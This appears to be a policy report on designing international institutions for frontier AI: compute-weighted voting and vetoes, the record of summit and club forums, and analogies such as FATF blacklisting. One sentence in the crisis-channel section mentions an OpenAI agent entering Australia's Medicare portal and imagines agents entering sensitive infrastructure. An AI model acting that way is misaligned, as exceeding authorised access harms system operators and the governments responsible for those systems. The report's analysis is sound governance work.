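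Industrial states won this arrangement in 1994, after the United States and others refused to join under the original terms. Commentators disagree about whether it gives the United States a veto. UNCLOS Debate's *1994 Agreement does not give U.S. a true veto* sets out the argument that it doesn't, because most decisions don't require consensus. The exception is the mining rules, which the Council has to adopt by consensus. In 2021 Nauru triggered a clause that gave the Council two years to finish them. The Council missed the deadline and still hadn't adopted the rules at the end of 2025.

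The United States never joined, despite having a reserved seat, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law. A state may therefore reject a formula even after it was rewritten largely to satisfy that state.

### One vote against

In the Security Council, a single permanent member can defeat any resolution that doesn't concern procedure by voting against it, but not by abstaining. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a resolution urging states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, but it failed because Russia voted against it.

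In 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, offered to place atomic energy under an international authority, on condition that no state could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto, and the UN commission discussing the plan achieved almost nothing before the UN dissolved it in 1952. The United States and Russia would probably both reject a similar condition for AI today, since each could be the one facing punishment.

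### The same rules with AI compute

Compute is an obvious basis for votes on frontier AI because it roughly measures how much AI development a state could restrain. The examples below use the newest estimate given earlier, with 72% of compute in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere.

If votes followed compute and a simple majority could decide, the United States would decide everything alone. Raising the threshold would reduce its power, but in steps. The Banzhaf index measures each voter's power by counting the winning combinations that would fail if that voter left, as a share of the total for all voters. The table uses the 72–10–18 split and treats all the other states as a single bloc, which overstates their power because 191 governments rarely agree.

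| Votes needed | Combinations that can pass a text | US power | China's power | Power of all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | US alone, or with anyone | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Two-thirds | US alone, or with anyone | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | US and China; US and others; all three | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 85% | US and others; all three | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | All three | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The United States can block a decision at every threshold, because all other members together hold only 28% of the votes. China's 10% cannot change the outcome at two-thirds. It can at 75%, but not at 85%, where the United States and China together would have only 82%. China can block a decision alone only when the threshold is above 90%.

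The choice of estimate also matters. On the older 75–15–10 split from Pilz and colleagues, the United States would meet a 75% threshold alone. Under an 85% threshold, China's 15% would fall just short of a veto, but 15.1% would let it block any decision. A dispute over a few smuggled chip shipments could then settle who has a veto, so a treaty should not depend on such uncertain numbers.

Most of the rules above combine a measure of this kind with a count of states. The next table assumes that all 193 UN members join and vote, and again uses the 72–10–18 split.

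| Rule | What a text needs | Can the US block it alone? | Can China block it alone? | Smallest number of states without an individual veto that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of states | 129 states | No | No | 65 |
| Montreal, 1987: two-thirds of states with half the compute | 129 states, including the US | Yes | No | 65 |
| GEF: 60% of states with 60% of the compute | 116 states, including the US | Yes | No | 78 |
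| Montreal, 1990: two-thirds of states, with majorities among developers (US and China) and among others | 129 states, including both | Yes | Yes | 65 |
| IAEA: simple majority of a board of 35 | 18 board members | No | No | 18 |

Under the 1987 rule and the GEF rule, compute's only effect is to give the United States a veto. China would have no reason to sign a treaty that let the United States and 128 other states impose limits on Chinese companies. The United States would reject a plain two-thirds vote for a similar reason. The 1990 rule of separate majorities is the only one in the table that both might accept for binding limits, and it stops them from imposing a text on the rest. The G77 has more than enough members to block a decision under any of the first four rules if it stays united. The 79 states that supported the Russian draft in November 2026 would not have been enough to pass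 it under any of those four rules.

The definition of a developer state matters as much as the threshold. If the developer group contains only the United States and China, a majority requires both. If Britain, France and South Korea joined because their companies also build notable models, they could outvote the United States and China three to two. The United States and China would therefore insist on being named in the treaty, or on a compute test within the group. Other governments might object that a list of two would be out of date as soon as a third country caught up.

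In the simple model used earlier for consensus, the expected strictness of a text negotiated by the United States and China alone is one-third, on a scale from 0 to 1. When 191 other states join and all must agree, it falls to 0.005. Under the separate majorities it falls only to about 0.23 (the integral of (1 − x)² from 0 to one-third, which is 19/81), because the text has to suit the two developer states and two-thirds of all members, instead of the least willing government in the world. Because the model is so simple, the ranking of the three results is more reliable than the numbers.

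### Boards for an AI agency

Proposals for an international AI agency tend to cover its functions in more detail than its voting rules. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world might eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI, and Guterres welcomed the idea. The same year Lewis Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions, one each to assess risks, set and monitor standards, spread access to the technology, and run safety research. Separating these functions helps in designing votes, because powerful states need protection in a body that sets limits but not in one that only publishes science. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body considered an agency but did not recommend creating one yet.

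In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought suggested a different model, the satellite organisation Intelsat. It is a close parallel because one country had nearly all the technology. When Intelsat began in 1964, the American company Comsat had 61% of the votes. To stop Comsat from deciding alone, members agreed that important decisions needed a vote share 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's. If votes were allocated by share of AI compute today, that rule would set the threshold at 84.5%, and the threshold would fall automatically if the American share fell.

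Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1973 tied each member's votes to its use of the satellites and capped them at 40%. A decision needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their voting shares. The United States could usually block a decision, but not if nearly all the other governors supported it. Its voting share fell to roughly a quarter by the 1980s as other countries used the system more, and these adjustments didn't require new treaties. But Intelsat sold its members a service they wanted, whereas an agency that limits AI training would be restricting its members.

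If a frontier AI body copied the IAEA's Board, governments would argue over eight of the ten designated seats, because only the United States and China clearly belong among the "most advanced". Belgium's 1956 argument would favour suppliers such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but Taiwan, also a supplier, could not take a seat.

The board could also use different rules for different decisions. A simple majority would suit findings of fact, such as whether a state had reported an incident. The Iran vote shows that a board can make such a finding even when two powerful members object. Under Trager and colleagues' proposal for certifying countries, certificates would mean little if a developer state could veto the loss of its own. New limits on training would need the consent of both developer states, because their governments would have to enforce them.

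Inspections could go ahead unless the board voted to stop them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has this rule for inspections that one member demands of another. To stop an inspection, 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members must vote against it within 12 hours, so a suspected state would need broad support to block one. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, so the rule is untested.

### How hard formulas are to change

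Any formula based on today's AI industry would need revision, and international bodies have a poor record of revising theirs, with the IAEA the worst case. In 1988 a working group tried six ways of apportioning seats, including by population, nuclear power, research capability and financial contribution, and concluded that looking for a single ideal factor was futile. Mayhew reports that an expert group in the 1990s largely agreed on which criteria should count but not on how much weight to give each.

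In 1999 the General Conference approved a larger Board of 43. The change needs acceptance by two-thirds of the agency's members, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had accepted. Acceptances rose by eight between 2017 and 2025, or one a year. The number required rose faster, by 24 between 2007 and 2025, because new states keep joining. At these rates the amendment is getting further from taking effect.

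It also requires the agency to assign every member to a region, on a list that 90% of those voting approve. The agency has no such list, partly because Arab states have objected to placing Israel in their group. Twelve members belong to no region and so cannot stand for election to the Board. Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join one before the Far East group admitted it in late 2025. An organisation with universal membership can therefore still exclude members from the body that makes its decisions.

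At the IMF, the states that would lose votes can prevent a redistribution. A quota cannot change without the consent of the member concerned, and the United States can block any new distribution. A review that ended in 2020 left quotas unchanged. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, describe the review due in 2028 as the first opportunity since 2010 to alter vote shares significantly. They cite the reluctance of the United States and Japan to give China a much larger role. China has about 6% of the votes and around a sixth of the world economy. The Security Council has changed size only once, from 11 to 15 members in 1965, because any amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members.

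Two formulas did change quickly. The Montreal Protocol replaced its consumption test within three years of adopting it, and the GEF dropped World Bank-style voting three years after it began. In both cases the states with more weight needed something from the others, since ozone protection would fail if India and China expanded their use of CFCs. Even the GEF is harder to change now. Under a draft decision in the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), an assembly of the participants approves a new text by consensus, and then the agencies that run GEF projects and the World Bank, as trustee, must adopt it under their own rules.

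Compute would go out of date faster than any of these measures, since the American share of each year's new chips has risen sharply since 2024. A treaty could recalculate the weights every year, as Intelsat did with satellite use, but that would reward states for building more data centres, which is odd for a treaty meant to restrain AI. Counting only past compute, as the Protocol used 1986 as the base year for its limits, would remove that reward but freeze the weights.

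Compute is also harder to count than money. The IMF knows what each member has paid in, but an AI agency would have to decide whether a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents from an American owner counts for Malaysia, China or the United States. As the earlier estimates showed, the choice can halve or double China's share. Governments might declare every chip to gain votes, or hide some to avoid inspection. Naming the developer states in the text avoids most of this counting, though someone would still have to decide when to add a state.

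States with little weight rarely leave the IMF, because they may need its loans. They would have less reason to stay in an AI agency with no money to lend, so there is a case for offering members benefits such as access to models or help with security. Stronger states have built alternatives. China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank while the IMF reforms were waiting for Congress, and the bank opened in the month the reforms took effect. Britain, France and Germany joined, but the United States and Japan did not. Major decisions there need the support of two-thirds of the governors, holding three-quarters of the votes, so China can veto them with its share of about 26%.

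## What club forums have delivered on frontier AI

Powerful states that dislike a universal body's voting rules can work through a smaller group instead. The United States and its allies have mostly done this on frontier AI since 2023, so there is now a record to judge. The argument for small groups is older and comes largely from deadlocks over trade and climate change.

### Why fewer states might agree on more

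In his 2009 essay "Minilateralism", Moisés Naím, then editor of Foreign Policy, advised governments to bring together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. For climate change he put the number at 20, because the 20 biggest polluters produced about 75% of greenhouse gases. The same method gives a much smaller number for frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China have about 82% of the computing power installed since 2022.

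The political scientist David Victor made a related case in *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011). He wanted a few large emitters to start with conditional offers, each saying what it would do if the others did their part, and to admit more countries later. A government can risk offering more this way because it can withdraw the offer if nobody matches it.

Robert Falkner of the London School of Economics examined the reasoning behind such proposals in *A Minilateral Solution for Global Climate Change?* (2016). Supporters expect bargaining to be easier among few parties. Seven states form 21 pairs that might have to settle something between them, while 193 form 18,528. A small group can also reserve benefits for its members, such as technology or market access, which gives outsiders a reason to join and members a reason to keep their promises. It can also give great powers the larger role they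 expect, in return for more responsibility. Falkner thought climate clubs could help in all these ways but were unlikely to overcome the conflicts of interest that had prevented an ambitious agreement.

The United States has AI benefits it could reserve for club members. Tanner and colleagues report that, after Washington suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. Washington could have offered that access in exchange for safety rules. So far it hasn't, and several specialists in the discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise wondered what Pax Silica had to offer at all.

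### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park is the high point of club forums' record on frontier AI. The United States, China, 26 other states and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to hold more summits and support a shared scientific report, but accepted no specific duties. On the second day, ten states and the EU, but not China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release.

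At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 states and the EU promised to define thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China attended but did not sign. Shared thresholds would have been the first step towards a common limit on development, but the Paris summit of February 2025 adopted none.

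France had widened the summit's agenda to include jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. About 60 states, including China, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was not clear enough about governance in practice and did not adequately address national security. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety.

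A year later, the United States signed again, this time the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, and the Indian government portal Vikaspedia (2026) gives a later total of 91. China, Britain and Russia also signed (ThePrint, 2026). The declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive shift away from hazards and towards spreading AI's benefits. Fortune (2026) reports that the week brought plenty of investment, but that some people who had hoped for a real change in how the world governs AI left with mixed feelings.

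The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while the content on frontier risk shrank. I would not put much weight on this as evidence that wider membership weakens what states agree on, because each host chose its own theme and the American government that had supported Bletchley lost the 2024 election. The G7, which has only seven members, also moved away from the subject.

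### Whether companies kept the Seoul promises

The most specific result of the Seoul summit was a promise by sixteen companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). No other summit text comes as close to limiting development. But each company decides for itself how much risk is too much, and the governments that collected the promises did not appoint anyone to enforce them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledges and said that regulation would have to accompany them, Tech Monitor reports.

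The companies were to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. In February 2025 a watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), reviewed all sixteen signatories and reported that companies had fallen short. The group campaigns for stricter oversight, so its grading may be severe, but other researchers also found the results weak. They scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the highest score, Anthropic's, was 34%.

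A company can score low without breaking its commitments, because vague commitments are easy to keep. The clearest complaint about a company's conduct concerns Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a detailed safety report. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and no procedure existed to settle the dispute.

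The Chinese company Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, also signed in Seoul, but it was not among the twelve companies whose frameworks the researchers scored. The voluntary pledge included a Chinese developer that the G7 could not reach, but it seems to have obtained little from Zhipu.

The pledges did give legislators something to build on. California's legislature turned the promise to publish safety frameworks into a legal requirement for large developers with SB 53, which also requires them to report serious incidents. The law applies to companies that made no pledge in Seoul as well.

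### The G7's code and the institutes' tests

The G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023 lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, including testing models throughout their life, reporting incidents and protecting model weights. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme for it. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but also several that build no frontier models.

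In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers presented an updated version of the Hiroshima process reporting scheme, which uses more sources of data and encourages companies to classify incidents in the same way. A month later, at the Évian summit, G7 leaders had lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and adopted nine declarations. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. The reporting scheme continues, but companies now have less reason to think that heads of government care whether they take part.

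The network of national AI institutes does more practical work. Its members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method, or in how a laboratory runs the model, could change the results. Under a future treaty with limits based on tests, two governments could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it had passed.

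The network can't order a company to hand over a model, so access depends on national arrangements, which in the United States are voluntary. CAISI, the American institute, has testing agreements with five leading developers, the latest signed in May 2026. In June an executive order invited companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but it put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge and left CAISI's parent agency with a consultative role. If the important tests move to intelligence agencies, foreign institutes may see less of the results.

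### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, form the smallest possible club. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

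The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms. The agreement is therefore written down in two parallel announcements. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before the next summit that he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry's account says AI should stay under human control but names no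 limits on military systems. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no content, timetable or method. The governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, within their existing trade consultations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Holding the dialogue within trade talks brings in senior officials with authority to make deals, but also exposes it to trade disputes. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened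 countermeasures.

### Whether clubs went deeper

| Forum | What members agreed | In writing? | Who checks? | Is China in it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; more meetings | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | To work on risk thresholds | Yes | Nobody; Paris adopted none | Attended, did not sign |
| Seoul companies, 2024 | Frameworks, and no development if risks stay too high | Yes | Outside researchers and campaigners | Some companies |
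| Paris, 2025 | Principles on inclusive and sustainable AI | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Principles and voluntary initiatives | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| G7 code, 2023 | Eleven actions for developers | Yes | The OECD publishes companies' own answers | No |
| Institute network, 2024 | Joint tests and shared methods | Yes | Members compare results | No |
| US–China, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | In separate announcements | Nobody | Yes |
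| US–China, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions | Not in any joint text | Nobody | Yes |

None of these agreements requires governments to limit model training, and none sets a penalty for violations. The United States and China have not published any agreed limit on what their companies may develop. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

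The EU's AI Act is a stronger case for small groups. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The EU's 27 states agreed to this, so a limited group can go further than the 193 UN members have. But the EU has a parliament, courts and majority voting that took decades to build, and no AI club has these. EU members also had few frontier developers of their own to restrain.

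Small forums help when the number of parties makes agreement hard. Between Washington and Beijing, the obstacle is that each fears the other would gain from its restraint, and that fear is just as strong when only the two of them negotiate. In the same interview in which he praised the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Falkner's doubt about climate clubs therefore seems to apply to AI too.

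But a change in what states do counts as depth even if they accept no limit on development. No government had an AI safety institute before Bletchley, and a year later ten members had formed a network. Some governments would probably have set one up anyway, but the summits gave governments a deadline and something to announce. The institutes have since produced knowledge that governments need before they can regulate, such as the results of joint British and American tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

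A crisis channel could also matter a great deal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents entering sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, and asks how one government would convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, because slow messages had made that crisis more dangerous. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call.

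The reply succeeds for the institutes because anyone can examine their work. It is premature for the channel because the two governments have not yet said when they would use it. Even a good channel would mainly keep an accident from becoming a conflict, and a company could still train a model that nobody can control.

### What leaving out China costs

The G7, the OECD, the institute network and Pax Silica all exclude China, which leaves their members somewhat freer to share test results. These results can show exactly how a model helps an attacker, and governments are more willing to give them to allies than to a rival whose hackers might use them.

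But excluding China leaves the second-largest developer state outside the only forum where governments test models together. British and American testers can examine a Chinese model once a company publishes its weights, but by then nobody can withdraw it. A closed Chinese model could be even harder to examine. China's presence at the Bletchley summit also didn't prevent governments from agreeing on the most explicit warning about frontier AI of any summit, which China signed. That is a single case, though, and signing a warning is easier than giving outside testers access to a laboratory.

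China's own club, the World AI Cooperation Organization, has grown to 37 members, mostly in the Global South, while Pax Silica has 26, according to The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. Specialists in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said the Chinese organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also warned that the two groups could deepen the divide between the American and Chinese camps, and that the countries might adopt different technical standards for AI agents.

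Some governments are working with both sides. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Australia signed a new Pax Silica declaration in November and within days agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance. A country with its own institute, membership in the network and a dialogue with Beijing could pass on testing methods that Washington would not share directly, but only to the extent its American partners allowed.

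## How club-made rules become universal through the UN

A small group of governments can write a standard, try it on themselves and then seek wider adoption through regional bodies, an endorsement by the UN General Assembly or a binding decision of the Security Council. A few states settle the details, and those that join later find the text already written. Governments have tried versions of this sequence on money laundering, weapons smuggling, the diamond trade and company taxes, and it has worked much better on some than on others.

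### The Financial Action Task Force

In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to set common rules to stop drug traffickers from laundering money (disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income). *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) lists the founders as the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other states, including Australia and Switzerland. In 1990 the FATF published forty recommendations on the laws governments should pass and the checks banks should make. After the attacks of September 2001 it added more on terrorist financing. None of the recommendations is legally binding.

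The FATF now has about 40 members, including China, but FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in its network because most of the others belong to regional bodies that have promised to apply the same recommendations. Roughly four in five jurisdictions in the network therefore follow rules on which they have no vote of their own.

Assessors from other governments grade each country on its laws and on how well those laws work. Since 2010, a country with too many failing grades and too little improvement has risked being put on a public list. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their problems by an agreed date. The blacklist is for the worst cases, and at the end of October 2026 it contained only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

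The Security Council backed the FATF's standards in stages. In July 2005 it adopted resolution 1617, reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Sanctions Against Al-Qaida, Taliban* (2005). In the first paragraph the Council orders all states to freeze the assets of listed terrorists, using the word "decides", but in the seventh it only "strongly urges" them to apply the FATF's standards. The meeting lasted two minutes, though the members had presumably negotiated beforehand.

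In March 2019 the Council went further with resolution 2462, its first devoted to terrorist financing. Paragraph 5 requires all states to make funding terrorists a serious crime (quoted by the Charity & Security Network). The resolution also stresses the FATF's "essential role" in setting global standards (United Nations (2019)). This endorses the FATF as the rule-maker without making its recommendations binding.

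### What the list changed

With resolution 1373 in September 2001, the Council had already ordered every state to criminalize terrorist financing. The order had little visible effect for years. Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a book on the FATF, said in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that fewer than ten countries had such laws in 2001 and about 20 had strong ones in 2009. Some six years later, after the new list of 2010, more than 100 did.

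Morse compared how quickly countries listed by the FATF and unlisted countries passed strong laws. In 2009, none of the countries that the FATF would later list had a strong law, while about 20% of those it never listed did. After 60 months, almost all the listed countries had one, against about 25% of the others, and she estimates that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. Many listed countries passed one sooner than unlisted countries such as Germany and Brazil.

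In her article *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse argues that the pressure came through banks. Regulators require banks to identify their customers and check riskier ones more closely, and they fined banks nearly $2 billion in 2021 for failing to do so. A public list gives banks an easy way to decide which countries are risky. Payments to a listed country become slower and more expensive, and its banks then lobby their government for stricter laws, which banks rarely do. In the Philippines, the companies that handle money sent home by migrants also pushed for reform. Morse found that the countries most dependent on cross-border banking complied fastest.

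Researchers disagree about how much money listed countries lose. Morse estimated that cross-border bank lending to them fell by about 14%. Other political scientists reran the analysis and found that missing data had left only ten of the 47 listed countries in the model. With all 47 included, the estimated fall was about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

Lagarda and Verastegui, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, found that inflows of money fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP around the dates when the FATF published its decisions, mostly in emerging and developing economies. Only 40 to 70% of the loss reversed after the FATF removed a country from the list. Their method compares countries with themselves over short periods, which suits sudden announcements better, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

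Fear of losing access to banks may have led officials to pass laws even if the actual loss would have been small. Listing also came with a plan that named the missing law, so Morse's comparison can't fully separate fear of the markets from direct pressure by the FATF. Under either explanation, the list had a larger role than the 2001 order.

But passing a law is easier than enforcing it. At a press conference on 30 October 2026, FATF president Giles Thomson said that assessors had rated effectiveness as low for 84% of the outcomes they examined in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Morse adds that some banks responded to the rules by leaving small, poor markets. For a while, no foreign bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru.

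### Smuggled weapons and conflict diamonds

The Security Council can also make a rule universal without the slow spread through regional bodies. In 2003 and 2004 the world learned that the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had run a network selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The arms treaties mostly bound governments, not private smugglers. The United States proposed a resolution to address this, the five permanent members spent months agreeing on the wording, and the Council unanimously adopted it as resolution 1540 in April 2004. It requires every state to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control exports of the materials.

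The resolution leaves each state to decide which goods to control, and many copy the lists of clubs such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which exports need a licence. More than 180 states have sent at least one report to the resolution's committee, which connects states that need help with donors. The committee keeps no list of offenders, and many states still lack some of the required laws, especially on biological materials. The five permanent members, who all have nuclear weapons, accepted no limit on their own arsenals.

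The rules for trading diamonds developed differently. Rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone were funding their wars with rough diamonds, and in May 2000 African producing states met companies and campaigners in Kimberley, South Africa. The General Assembly endorsed the idea of a certificate for rough diamonds that December, while governments were still designing it. The Kimberley Process began operating in January 2003. Its members may trade rough diamonds only with one another, so a country that stays out loses most of its legal market. In 2004 members removed the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for, and readmitted it three years later. The scheme now has about 60 participants, counting the EU as one, and covers almost all production.

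Every newcomer to the Kimberley Process gets the same veto as the founders, which has made the rules nearly impossible to update. They cover only diamonds that finance rebels against recognised governments, so they did not apply when Zimbabwean soldiers killed diamond diggers at Marange in 2008. The campaign group Global Witness, which had helped to start the scheme, left it in 2011. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it could block action on its own diamonds, so the G7 governments, a much smaller club, banned them separately from January 2024.

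### Why tax rules moved to the UN

The OECD followed a similar sequence with company taxes. In 2015 its members and the G20 agreed on measures against multinationals that shift profits to tax havens. The next year the OECD opened the work to other countries through a body called the Inclusive Framework, which now has more than 140 members. Newcomers had to accept four minimum standards that the smaller group had already written. They could take part in later decisions as formal equals, but many had few specialists to send. In October 2021 the members agreed on a minimum tax of 15%, a rate the G7 had backed that June, but Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka refused to join the deal.

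Nigeria then helped lead the African states' effort to move tax cooperation to the UN. In December 2022 the Assembly agreed without a vote to begin talks on it. The Assembly held votes when African states asked for a binding convention.

| Date | Decision | For–against–abstaining in committee | For–against–abstaining in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Begin talks at the UN | | No vote |
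| November and December 2023 | Start work on a framework convention | 125–48–9 | 111–46–10 |
| November and December 2024 | Adopt the terms for negotiating it | 125–9–46 | 119–9–43 |

The United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on International Tax Cooperation* records the 2023 debate over a UN tax convention. Britain proposed replacing "framework convention" with "framework", which would have removed the promise of legal force. The proposal lost by 107 votes to 55. South Africa's delegate criticized the "monopoly that rich country clubs have held" over tax rules. The American delegate said the plan would undermine reforms that 141 jurisdictions had backed. Switzerland warned that rules adopted by a simple majority would not be widely applied.

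Opposition fell less by 2024 than the drop from 48 votes to nine suggests. The United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions* shows that 48 states voted against keeping one paragraph of the text and 47 against another, before most of them abstained on the whole text. The EU, which had asked for those separate votes, objected that the text did not mention broad consensus.

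In February 2025 the American delegation walked out of the first meeting of the negotiating committee. The Trump administration had also rejected the club's rules, announcing that the OECD deal had no force in the United States. The other governments are still negotiating a convention and two protocols, one on taxing services sold across borders and one on tax disputes, and are due to send the texts to the Assembly in late 2027. In January 2026 the Inclusive Framework adopted the exemption for American companies that the G7 had agreed the previous June. The United States, a founder of the club, got the rules changed within a year of rejecting them, while Nigeria had to start a new negotiation at the UN.

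### Sanctions, help and the right to revise

The cases suggest that a club's rules are more likely to spread when states that ignore them face consequences, poorer states get help to comply, and states that join later have some way to change the text.

| Rules | Cost of ignoring them | Help with compliance | Say for states that join later | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF recommendations | Public listing, and costlier banking or the fear of it | Action plans, training through regional bodies | Consultation, but no vote for most | Laws nearly everywhere, weak enforcement in the poorest states |
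| Resolution 1540 | No specific penalty | A committee matches states with donors | None over the original text | Nearly universal reporting, uneven laws |
| Kimberley Process | Loss of legal trade in rough diamonds | Review visits and technical advice | A veto for every participant | Wide coverage, outdated definition |
| OECD tax rules | A place on the EU's list of tax havens; other states collect the missing tax | Training for tax officials | Equal in form, weak in practice | Rival negotiations at the UN |

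Sanctions seem to matter most for getting laws passed, judging by terrorist financing before and after 2010, but they weren't enough for tax. The FATF gives latecomers less formal say than the Inclusive Framework does, yet it has faced no revolt comparable to the one over tax. A likely reason is that tax rules divide money among governments, so a finance minister can see what her country loses. Rules against terrorist financing impose costs on poor countries, but that money doesn't go to rich ones.

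The same difference could arise in AI. A duty to prosecute people who use AI to design pathogens resembles the FATF's rules, and states might accept it from a club if they got help. A rule about which countries may buy advanced chips or train large models would affect how countries share the economic gains from AI, so developing states would have the same reasons to take it to the UN as they had with tax.

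### How far the clubs' AI principles have spread

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, with the support of its 36 members and six other countries. The G20 adopted their main points almost word for word the following month. This brought in China, India and Russia, which are not OECD members. The three had no vote on the changes when the OECD revised its text in 2024.

The G7's Hiroshima process gained supporters through a "Friends Group", which Japan launched in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. The group backs the G7's guiding principles and code of conduct, but China is not a member, and members have no formal power to amend the code. The American-led General Assembly resolution of March 2024 used the G7's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", but all 193 member states negotiated that text.

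All three texts spread quickly because they required little of governments. The principles state that AI systems should be robust and accountable, but no assessor could fail a country on such general terms. Without a way to fail countries, there can be no list of those that fall short, and so nothing for a bank or its equivalent to act on. The texts have given most of the world only a shared vocabulary, though this may make a later standard easier to write.

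### What a frontier safety standard would need

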